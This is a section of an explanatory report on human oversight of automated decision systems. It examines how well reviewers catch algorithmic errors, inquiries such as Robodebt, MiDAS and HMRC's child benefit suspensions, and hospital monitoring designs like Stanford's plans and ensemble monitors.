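For a time, a software fault caused a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show call screeners some miscalculated scores. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county has used the tool since 2016. It estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. Knowing when the tool was wrong makes it easier to judge whether screeners catch its errors.

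De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. Grimon and Mills cite this finding as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's faults. The screeners had details of the new allegation and could look up the family's records, so they could recognise a serious case without relying on the score. However, they still followed some of the wrong scores, and their decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments overall after the county introduced it.

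Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the same tool in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Haim and Vaithianathan report that an earlier version of this research found that the tool reduced gaps between Black and white children in screening, case openings and removals from home. Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool.

### Why the override rate is not enough

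Two reviewers can override a system equally often with opposite results. Suppose each checks 1,000 decisions, 50 of which the AI got wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 40 | 5 |
| Overrides that introduce an error | 10 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 90 |

Both reviewers override 5% of decisions, but Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, while Reviewer B nearly doubles them. Overriding 50 decisions at random would correct two or three errors, and Reviewer B does little better. This problem also occurs in practice, as good and bad bail judges had similar override rates.

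A low override rate is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the AI is accurate, that reviewers have no time to check, or that they aren't really free to disagree. In the Polish job centres where managers prohibited overrides, the rate would have been zero however badly the algorithm sorted unemployed people.

Agreement doesn't show that the advice had any influence either. The Wisconsin judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations that the judge had not seen. In Colorado, access to the score did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children, so a manager who measured only how closely teams followed the score could have concluded that the tool had no effect. To tell good overrides from bad ones, an organisation has to find out what happened both when staff disagreed with the system and when they agreed.

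### A recruiting platform with and without AI

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that recruiters who looked at AI suggestions contacted a more gender-balanced set of candidates than recruiters who searched alone. The data came from 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works.

For each vacancy, the system suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could skip these suggestions or check them before searching the database. The company hid names, photos and gender from recruiters, so the researchers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names. They then divided women's contact rate by men's, much like the impact ratio in New York's bias audits.

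| Candidates | Ratio of women's contact rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the suggestions | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters clearly made the AI's selection more balanced. The evidence that seeing the AI's list improved their own searches is weaker, because the study was not randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the suggestions, based partly on the job's difficulty and industry.

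The two sets of vacancies appear to have differed before any recruiter acted. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list. The overall average was 0.70, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. This gap of about 0.03 is nearly as large as the 0.04 gap between the final choices for the two sets. Time pressure could also matter, because recruiters spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods and may be more likely to skip the suggestions then.

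The ratio measures balance across the whole database, not among people qualified for a particular job. Jobindex knows who replied, but not whom employers hired. Vacancies with a more balanced set of candidates received positive replies at a very slightly higher rate, so there was no sign that balance made the candidates less relevant.

### Where human judgement added something

The more successful reviewers had information that the system lacked. The Colorado teams and the Allegheny screeners knew what the caller had alleged, and the best bail judges knew about defendants' circumstances. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

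Having more information than the algorithm is not enough, though. The weaker bail judges had it too, but they put weight on details that predicted little. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar pattern in recruitment, where hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. The Colorado workers discussed each case as a group, knew what the score left out, and had seen examples in training where following it would have been wrong, all of which may have helped them use their knowledge well.

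In the mammography trial, radiologists saved time on low-risk examinations and gave the riskiest ones a second reading, so the benefit didn't depend on someone overruling the AI. By contrast, a bail judge who receives a risk score still has to decide every case and gains no extra time for the difficult ones.

None of these trials randomly varied information, teamwork or time, so comparisons between the services can suggest explanations but not test them. The services also measured success differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

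### Loss of skill after routine use

Relying on AI can make a reviewer worse at the task. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

A 2025 study examined how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it. Sánchez reports that they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted procedures afterwards. If AI use caused the whole drop, it lowered the doctors' detection rate by about a fifth.

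The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed could also explain the drop. For example, the mix of patients may have changed. If doctors found adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, a fall in the share of older patients from 67% to 37% would lower the overall rate from 28.4% to 22.4% without any loss of skill. That would be a very large shift, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop. Once a centre has AI, staff may also use it for the patients they consider most at risk, leaving easier or healthier patients in the unassisted group. Heavier workloads could also have lowered the rate.

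Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. A stronger study would follow doctors at centres with and without AI over the same period and measure their unassisted performance repeatedly, since a single drop can't show whether the loss is lasting or would reverse with a few weeks of practice. Both the measurements and the practice have a drawback for patients, because doctors will probably find fewer adenomas on days they work without the software.

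## Inquiries and court cases where oversight failed

Inquiries and lawsuits usually begin after a system has harmed people. Investigators can often obtain emails, minutes and briefings that researchers never see, so they can explain why nobody stopped the system sooner.

Several of the systems in these cases applied simple rules or compared records rather than using machine learning. The EDPS includes such systems in its discussion of oversight. That is reasonable, because an official checking a debt needs much the same authority, time and information whichever kind of system calculated it.

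### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to try to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging. This method spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights, even though benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

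Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She would then appear to owe money for the whole time she was on benefits.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of "a system of business rules" that could not go beyond the actions defined for it. Before the scheme, staff generally investigated a mismatch themselves, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Robodebt in effect moved this work to welfare recipients. The government asked them to explain the difference, and could use the average if they did not supply better evidence.

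Before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The Commission found that the proposal which later went to Cabinet was misleading. The scheme continued even though a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each tribunal decision dealt with one person's debt and left income averaging in place for everybody else. The Commission also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

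Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on income averaging, according to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. The Royal Commission into the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It reported in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's conclusion that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

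### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims. According to Government Technology, the system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, but the agency also referred some of the cases MiDAS started to investigators. The state later reviewed both the fully automated cases and the referred ones. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed; the last row is calculated from its percentages.

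| | Computer decided the case | Computer started the case and an investigator handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

The investigators may partly explain the lower rate in the second column, but the agency did not refer cases to them at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Either way, 44% is a very high reversal rate for decisions a person had handled.

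By May 2017, the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, essentially the same error as in Robodebt and again a simple rule. An investigator can't find this mistake by studying the quarterly figure more carefully, so someone has to ask the employer for weekly wages.

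In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, it had received the relevant information after the original decision but had not reopened the case.

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, they had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The review also shifted the burden of proof by reversing findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the reversals therefore show only that the state lacked evidence of fraud, though that is still a good reason to reverse a fraud penalty.

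Michigan's best-known error rate, 93%, came from an early review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figure of 85% is a better estimate for the cases the computer decided, and neither figure covers cases that involved staff.

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the combined total of appealed and reviewed cases. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions after 22 months, but the results of its early review did not appear until December 2016. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The state had already begun refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017.

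### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest risk scores. The officials did not receive the reasons for a score, so they did not know what to look for and could not check against the evidence whether the suspicion was justified.

This differs from DWP's blind checks on benefit advances. Telling a reviewer that a case is high-risk without saying why does not protect the reviewer's independence.

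The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had used nationality unlawfully in the model. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021. The administration had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

The model was only one cause. The administration also demanded the return of a whole year's benefits over small mistakes, such as an unpaid contribution to childcare costs, and the courts accepted this for years. Better reviews of the model's output would not have been enough, because an official who correctly identified a small mistake could still trigger a ruinous demand.

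### Child benefit and unused plane tickets

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad often lose their entitlement but may not tell HMRC. In 2024, HMRC began a pilot that compared benefit records with airline data from the Home Office to find claimants who seemed to have left the country for more than 12 weeks. The system used this fixed threshold rather than a model that learned from data.

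HMRC knew that the travel data could mislead, because they record intended journeys, which may not take place. During the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments and asked the remaining claimants for proof of residence only after this check. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how this changed when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025.

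| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Check for employment in Britain | Before payments stopped | At the end of the enquiry |
| Travel records covered | Past 12 months | Past five years |
| Letter to people who had travelled to most European countries | 6 pages | 14 pages, with over 70 questions |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Matches confirmed as ineligible | 54% | 38% |
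| Matches confirmed as eligible or removed after the employment check | 46% | 59% |

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. In May 2025, a workshop of operational and policy staff decided that the employment check was too complicated for the temporary staff to carry out first. Nobody formally assessed the risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

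The extension from 12 months to five years was an accident. HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matching the travel data had stayed about the same. A monitor that tracked only that share would also have missed the change. It would have been safer to check the dates in the data against the specification, or to investigate a few hundred matches before suspending anyone's payments.

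Families soon reported the problem. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never flew because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who left from Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland also appeared not to have returned. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* credits its own reporting and the Guardian's with revealing the errors. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, restored a simpler employment check, and let people confirm their eligibility by phone.

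By March 2026, HMRC had counted about 13,700 wrongful suspensions and 9,600 ineligible claimants, with 500 cases unresolved. In January, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* had reported the larger figure of 17,000, but that counted restored payments, whether or not the family had been confirmed as eligible. According to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, HMRC's head apologised after MPs criticised the department's approach.

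Moving the employment check explains only part of the fall in the ineligible share. HMRC attributes the fall to accepting confirmation by phone, which may have let through some people who could not have produced documents. The longer period of travel records may also have brought in more people who had since returned. Even the pilot had stopped payments to many eligible people. It confirmed 61% of its 3,656 enquiries as ineligible, leaving about 1,400 claimants whose payments HMRC had suspended without confirming that they had lost their entitlement. HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately, because the rate in its other child benefit checks was only 50%.

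HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with an initial limit of 50 new cases a week. It now checks employment first and gives claimants a month to respond before it stops their payments.

### Aged-care assessors who cannot change the result

Australian law now removes human authority over decisions about aged-care support at home. An assessor visits or phones an older person, enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and runs an algorithm that determines how much support they can receive. Another algorithm sets their priority. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it is not machine learning.

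Since 1 November 2025, nobody in the assessment process has been able to replace the algorithm's result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that an official told a Senate inquiry that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". The assessor can also confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Assessments of people with complex needs can take up to three hours, but the assessor's free-text notes do not affect the funding or priority level. They are used only to help plan the person's support afterwards.

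Officials justified the change by saying that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved 20% to 25% of home-care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. An override could bring back some of that inconsistency. This is a serious argument for common rules, but it doesn't require banning all exceptions. The department could allow overrides with written reasons and check whether some assessors use them far more often than others.

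The ban also removed a source of monitoring data. Officials could not tell the Senate how often assessors had challenged a result. If assessors could override results, frequent overrides for people with dementia, for example, might show that the rules underestimated their needs. Without overrides, the department has to rely on complaints from older people.

The complaints so far are hard to interpret. Officials told the inquiry that people had requested about 800 internal reviews, and that 24 of the 181 finalised reviews (13%) had changed the decision. Aged Care Guide gives a fuller count of 541 requests, in which reviewers affirmed 92 decisions, changed or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing, while people withdrew the other 215. Reviewers changed the decision in 24% of all these requests, but in 59% of those where they either affirmed or changed it. People who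 request a review are not a random sample, so neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often people received wrong ones, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The finding therefore concerns the safeguards, and the scale of any harm is still unknown. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt Commission's recommendations. One called for clear explanations, published rules and a way to seek review, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

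The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and an earlier law. That is a strong objection. Assessors could override the tool in an early trial in 2022, and such a trial provides little evidence about a service in which they can't.

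Politicians have moved towards restoring some discretion. The Senate passed an opposition bill to bring back the override, and the minister promised a different mechanism (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). In November, a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

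### Lawsuits over insurance and hiring

Three American lawsuits raise similar questions about private companies. The early rulings below decided only which claims could go ahead, not whether the allegations in the complaints were true.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the insurer used the estimates to stop paying for nursing care against doctors' advice, and that it disciplined employees who deviated from the estimates. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and good faith to proceed.

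The complaint also alleged that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Those figures can't establish the model's error rate. If 2 in every 1,000 refusals led to an appeal and nearly all of these succeeded, the other 998 could all be right or all be wrong. The high success rate would be a good reason to check a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

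In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software they used, PxDx, applied a simple rule that compared the diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna would cover for it. Cigna said that PxDx was not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though patients could still receive a bill. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue.

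*Mobley v. Workday* is partly about who made the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received only rejections. One came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests automation, but doesn't show whether the software used a learned score or a fixed requirement such as a particular degree.

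Workday denied discrimination and said its customers controlled their hiring decisions. In July 2024, the federal court in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. If the software only ranked applicants and the employers made their own decisions, Mobley would find it harder to show that Workday caused the rejections. Records of how many low-ranked applications each employer opened would be useful evidence for either side.

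### Why the reviewers could not correct the errors

In aged care, the assessor may know that a result is wrong but has no authority to replace it. The EDPS describes a similar weakness in Britain's 2020 school examinations, when the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

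In Michigan, the wage data were unsuited to the purpose, and in the Netherlands, officials did not know why a case had been flagged. Authority to overrule the system would not have been enough in either place, and more time would have helped only if reviewers could use it to gather new evidence. At HMRC, the evidence was in tax records, but the temporary staff lacked the experience to interpret it. The Cigna allegations concern time, since a doctor can't assess a patient's medical need in 1.2 seconds.

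Incentives can discourage staff from using a formal power to override a system. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that employees risked discipline if they departed from the model, though the court allowed the case to proceed without testing this allegation. HMRC's incentives were less direct, with performance measures that focused on suspected fraud and losses prevented. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume. A manager could therefore meet the targets while these families went without money.

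Robodebt and the child benefit scheme also made the affected person prove that the system was wrong, which can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency suspends 1,000 claims, of which 400 are ineligible and 600 are eligible. If a fifth of the eligible claimants don't answer a long letter and the agency treats silence as ineligibility, it will stop 120 valid claims and record 520 correct suspensions, for an apparent precision of 52% instead of 40%. A longer letter that fewer people answered would raise the figure further. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, so some of the cases it counted as ineligible may have been valid claims, though the auditors did not estimate how many.

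Giving people time to reply before stopping their payments reduces the harm but does not solve this measurement problem. An agency also has to follow up some of the people who never replied, because they might have moved abroad or might not have understood the letter.

Complaints could have provided an earlier warning in several cases. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout between August 2025 and February 2026. If it had recorded the reason for each call, a sudden cluster of calls from Northern Irish parents who had come home through Dublin would have pointed to a fault in the data. Repeated tribunal losses over the same calculation, as in Robodebt, are an even clearer signal because they suggest that the rule is wrong, whereas a single loss may reflect unusual circumstances.

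A low number of complaints provides little reassurance. HMRC told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. But people had to show financial loss or distress to be paid, and many may not have tried to claim. The total is small for about 13,700 wrongful suspensions, and it reflects who claimed compensation more than how much harm was done.

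### What case reports leave out

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so even if every known scandal involved a powerless reviewer, we would not know what share of systems with powerless reviewers end in scandal, or how many errors reviewers elsewhere catch. Harm is also easier to discover when many people suddenly lose money than when a system quietly denies people interviews. Child benefit errors came to light within about three months, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved.

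The reports can also make a failure look more predictable than it was. An inquiry that works backwards from the harm will find warnings, but organisations receive many warnings about harms that never happen. The Robodebt warnings were unusually specific, because officials identified the legal problem before the scheme began. HMRC's staff had no comparable warning of the accidental change to its travel data.

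Successful oversight rarely leaves such a detailed record. In HMRC's pilot, the employment check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. The families in those matches probably never knew that the travel data had marked them as missing. The check attracted public attention only after HMRC had moved it.

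## Designs for monitoring and review, and how well they have tested

HMRC's child benefit scheme had no single senior official in charge. A monitoring plan should prevent such gaps by stating in advance what to measure, who reviews the results and what they must do if a result is bad.

### Stanford's monitoring plans

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring plans that Stanford Health Care writes for its AI tools. Each plan covers system integrity (whether the tool runs without errors), performance (whether its output is accurate), and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). The plan specifies the measures, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do.

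*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives the measures for ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets language models read patients' records. The division of responsibility in the table comes from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the framework by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

| | What Stanford measures | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Response times, error codes, records processed | Data and software engineers |
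| Performance | Agreement with cases that experts have labelled, clinicians' feedback | Data scientists and specialists in clinical data |
| Impact | Share of flagged patients who receive the recommended follow-up, time saved | Business analysts and the managers of the service |

Many hospitals have not divided the work this way. A senior doctor at a major medical centre, interviewed for the study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, recalled that about five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything". The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations now make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model.

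ChatEHR runs seven automations, which apply fixed instructions to many records. For each one, Stanford keeps a set of test cases with answers from clinicians, and reruns the test whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying language model. It also periodically retrieves some of the test patients' records again and compares them with the old copies. Differences may be due to a problem with the data feed or a change in how staff document care.

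The standard for good performance depends on the task. One automation suggests patients who might be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they gave feedback on. Another flags possible infections after surgery. Its target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of the flags, because Stanford designed it to miss as few infections as possible.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often suggestions led to referrals. Of the hospice patients whom clinicians confirmed, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice care. Combined with the accuracy figure, that implies about 16 referrals for every 100 suggestions.

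### What triggers a change

OwnYourAI's summary mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions on retraining or retiring a tool. If these percentages refer to performance at launch, a tool that started with a precision of 40% would need attention if its precision fell below 30% or rose above 50%. Unexpected improvements should also be checked because someone may have changed the definition of the outcome. Censinet, which sells risk-management software, says in its guide *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare* that Stanford adjusts or retires the hospice tool if too many clinicians answer "Not relevant".

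Stanford's tool for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs, shows why a tool's impact should be measured separately from its accuracy. Tsering (2025) reports in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* that the model went live in May 2025. It picks out patients who may have the disease. Staff then ask them about symptoms, and the patient's doctor decides whether to refer them for a blood-flow test. OwnYourAI reports that a later review found some steps in this process below the required level. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients were then examined for the disease. Checking only the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

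The same summary says that a review led Stanford to expand the hospice tool after a pilot, and that monitoring has led Stanford to retire underperforming tools, though the summary names none. Stanford's senior managers sit on the governance committees, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), so the people who see the results can also end a project.

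Other designs specify the response in more detail. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system for medical images in which a breach of the limits starts a new validation while the model runs silently. If that does not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

### Gaps in feedback from users

Clinicians who comment on flagged patients can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page says the hospice tool screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients, so clinicians give no verdict on most charts. Stanford also adds clinicians' verdicts to its test cases. If these additions come only from flagged patients, the test set will gradually become less representative and worse at detecting missed patients. Having a clinician read a few randomly chosen unflagged charts would help.

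ChatEHR's chat window is harder to monitor because staff can ask it anything. Only about 5% of users rate its answers, so Shah and colleagues also checked a 10% sample of conversations, which contained 719 summaries. The summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the patient's record did not support, though half contained one or none. Users gave positive ratings to 73% of the patient-history summaries they rated. They may have missed many of the errors or considered them minor, but the comparison is rough because there were so few ratings.

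Voluntary feedback can also decline. Griot reports in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that users of another hospital assistant gave less feedback in routine use than during the pilot.

All this work costs money. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asked in Scientific American about AI in general, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that hospitals that treat monitoring as a general IT expense may not notice that their staff have no time for it. Most of the evidence on Stanford's plans comes from its own employees. It shows that monitoring can change decisions about tools, but it can't show how many errors the plans prevent because it includes no comparison with a hospital that monitored less.

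### Agreement among several models

Stanford's plans look for problems across many patients. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a way to warn a radiologist about a single case. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model works alongside software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans:

1. The hospital's main model reads the scan and reports a bleed or no bleed.
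2. Five other models, which have different designs but do the same task, read the scan independently.
3. The system calculates how many of the five agree with the main model, from 0% to 100%.
4. Thresholds convert the level of agreement into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the main model's answer.
5. The radiologist accepts the answer, looks more closely or asks for a second opinion.

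The method needs only the main model's answer, so a hospital can use it with commercial software whose workings are secret.

Fang and colleagues tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main model reported a bleed, low-confidence warnings improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were, and the benefit clearly outweighed the false alarms. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common, but if bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains.

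Suppose, for example, that the main model has cleared 1,000 scans as showing no bleed, and that the monitor flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 50 of the scans do show a bleed, the radiologist receives 40 useful warnings and 95 false ones. If only five do, the radiologist receives four useful warnings and about 100 false ones.

Agreement between the models is a good sign only if they tend to make different mistakes. The monitor's errors came mostly from very faint bleeds and features that look like bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult. It may therefore help least on the scans where radiologists most need it. The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race.

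A hospital that wants to monitor another kind of diagnosis has to train new models on labelled scans. Four or five models worked best, and the gains levelled off after about a quarter of the training data. These results are based on weighing corrected errors against false alarms in a collection of scans. A trial with working radiologists would be needed to find out whether they respond to the warnings as intended.

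### A record of every use

Noori and colleagues modelled MedLog on syslog, a standard way for computers to record events. Each MedLog record has nine fields:

- a header, with the time and a unique identifier;
- the model and its version;
- the person or program that used it;
- the patient or claim concerned;
- the inputs;
- any intermediate steps;
- the output;
- the outcome;
- feedback from users.

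The system opens a record each time the model starts, so it logs failed runs too, and it can add the outcome months later. To save space, a hospital can keep full details of every case during pilots and after major updates, and of only a sample of routine cases at other times. It can also store references to patients' data instead of copies.

Reviewers can use such a log to check overrides afterward. In the tetanus pilot in Vietnam, Noori and colleagues reviewed the case of one patient who progressed to the most severe stage of the disease. In the six hours before that, clinicians had dismissed or been unsure about five alerts, so some of those alerts may have been right.

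Reviewers can also use logs to detect when a model affects its own inputs. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration that the model detected.

MedLog does not solve the problem of missing labels. Clinicians annotated only 1,105 of the 3,406 records in Vietnam, and it can be hard to tell whether an outcome resulted from the AI's advice. Noori and colleagues suggest recording the strength of each such link. The log also records staff behaviour in detail, so a hospital needs rules on who may read it. Someone also has to analyse the log, so it needs an owner just as a model does.

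### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who commit to an answer before they see the AI's have an independent judgement to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that this and other forms of cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort, also benefited more than others.

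Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's output did not help in the heart-sound experiment either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was useful whether people saw its output before or after making their own judgment.

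Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer takes extra time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people have often found the most effective procedures frustrating. A reviewer who must do this 50 times a day might start entering any answer just to see the AI's. But even if the procedure doesn't improve decisions, it records reviewers' initial answers, so an organisation can count how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

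### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the AI's reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If a fraud model's explanation is that two claims share a bank account, a caseworker can check this in seconds. A chart of the 20 factors behind a score contains much less that the caseworker can verify. Explanations can even make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

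Displaying the AI's confidence is meant to show reviewers where to concentrate. Fang and colleagues report that doctors are more likely to use an AI's output when it comes with clear information about its confidence. This helps only if the confidence is well calibrated, because displaying high confidence makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In the study of 227 radiologists, AI advice did harm when the AI was uncertain, which suggests that software could instead withhold its advice in those cases.

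### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An organisation can also use the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 35 of the 50 errors. At six minutes a case, staff need 20 hours to review the uncertain cases, compared with 100 hours for all 1,000. They may also stay more alert, because more than one in six of the cases they see contains an error. If they catch 60% of the 35 errors, they correct 21.

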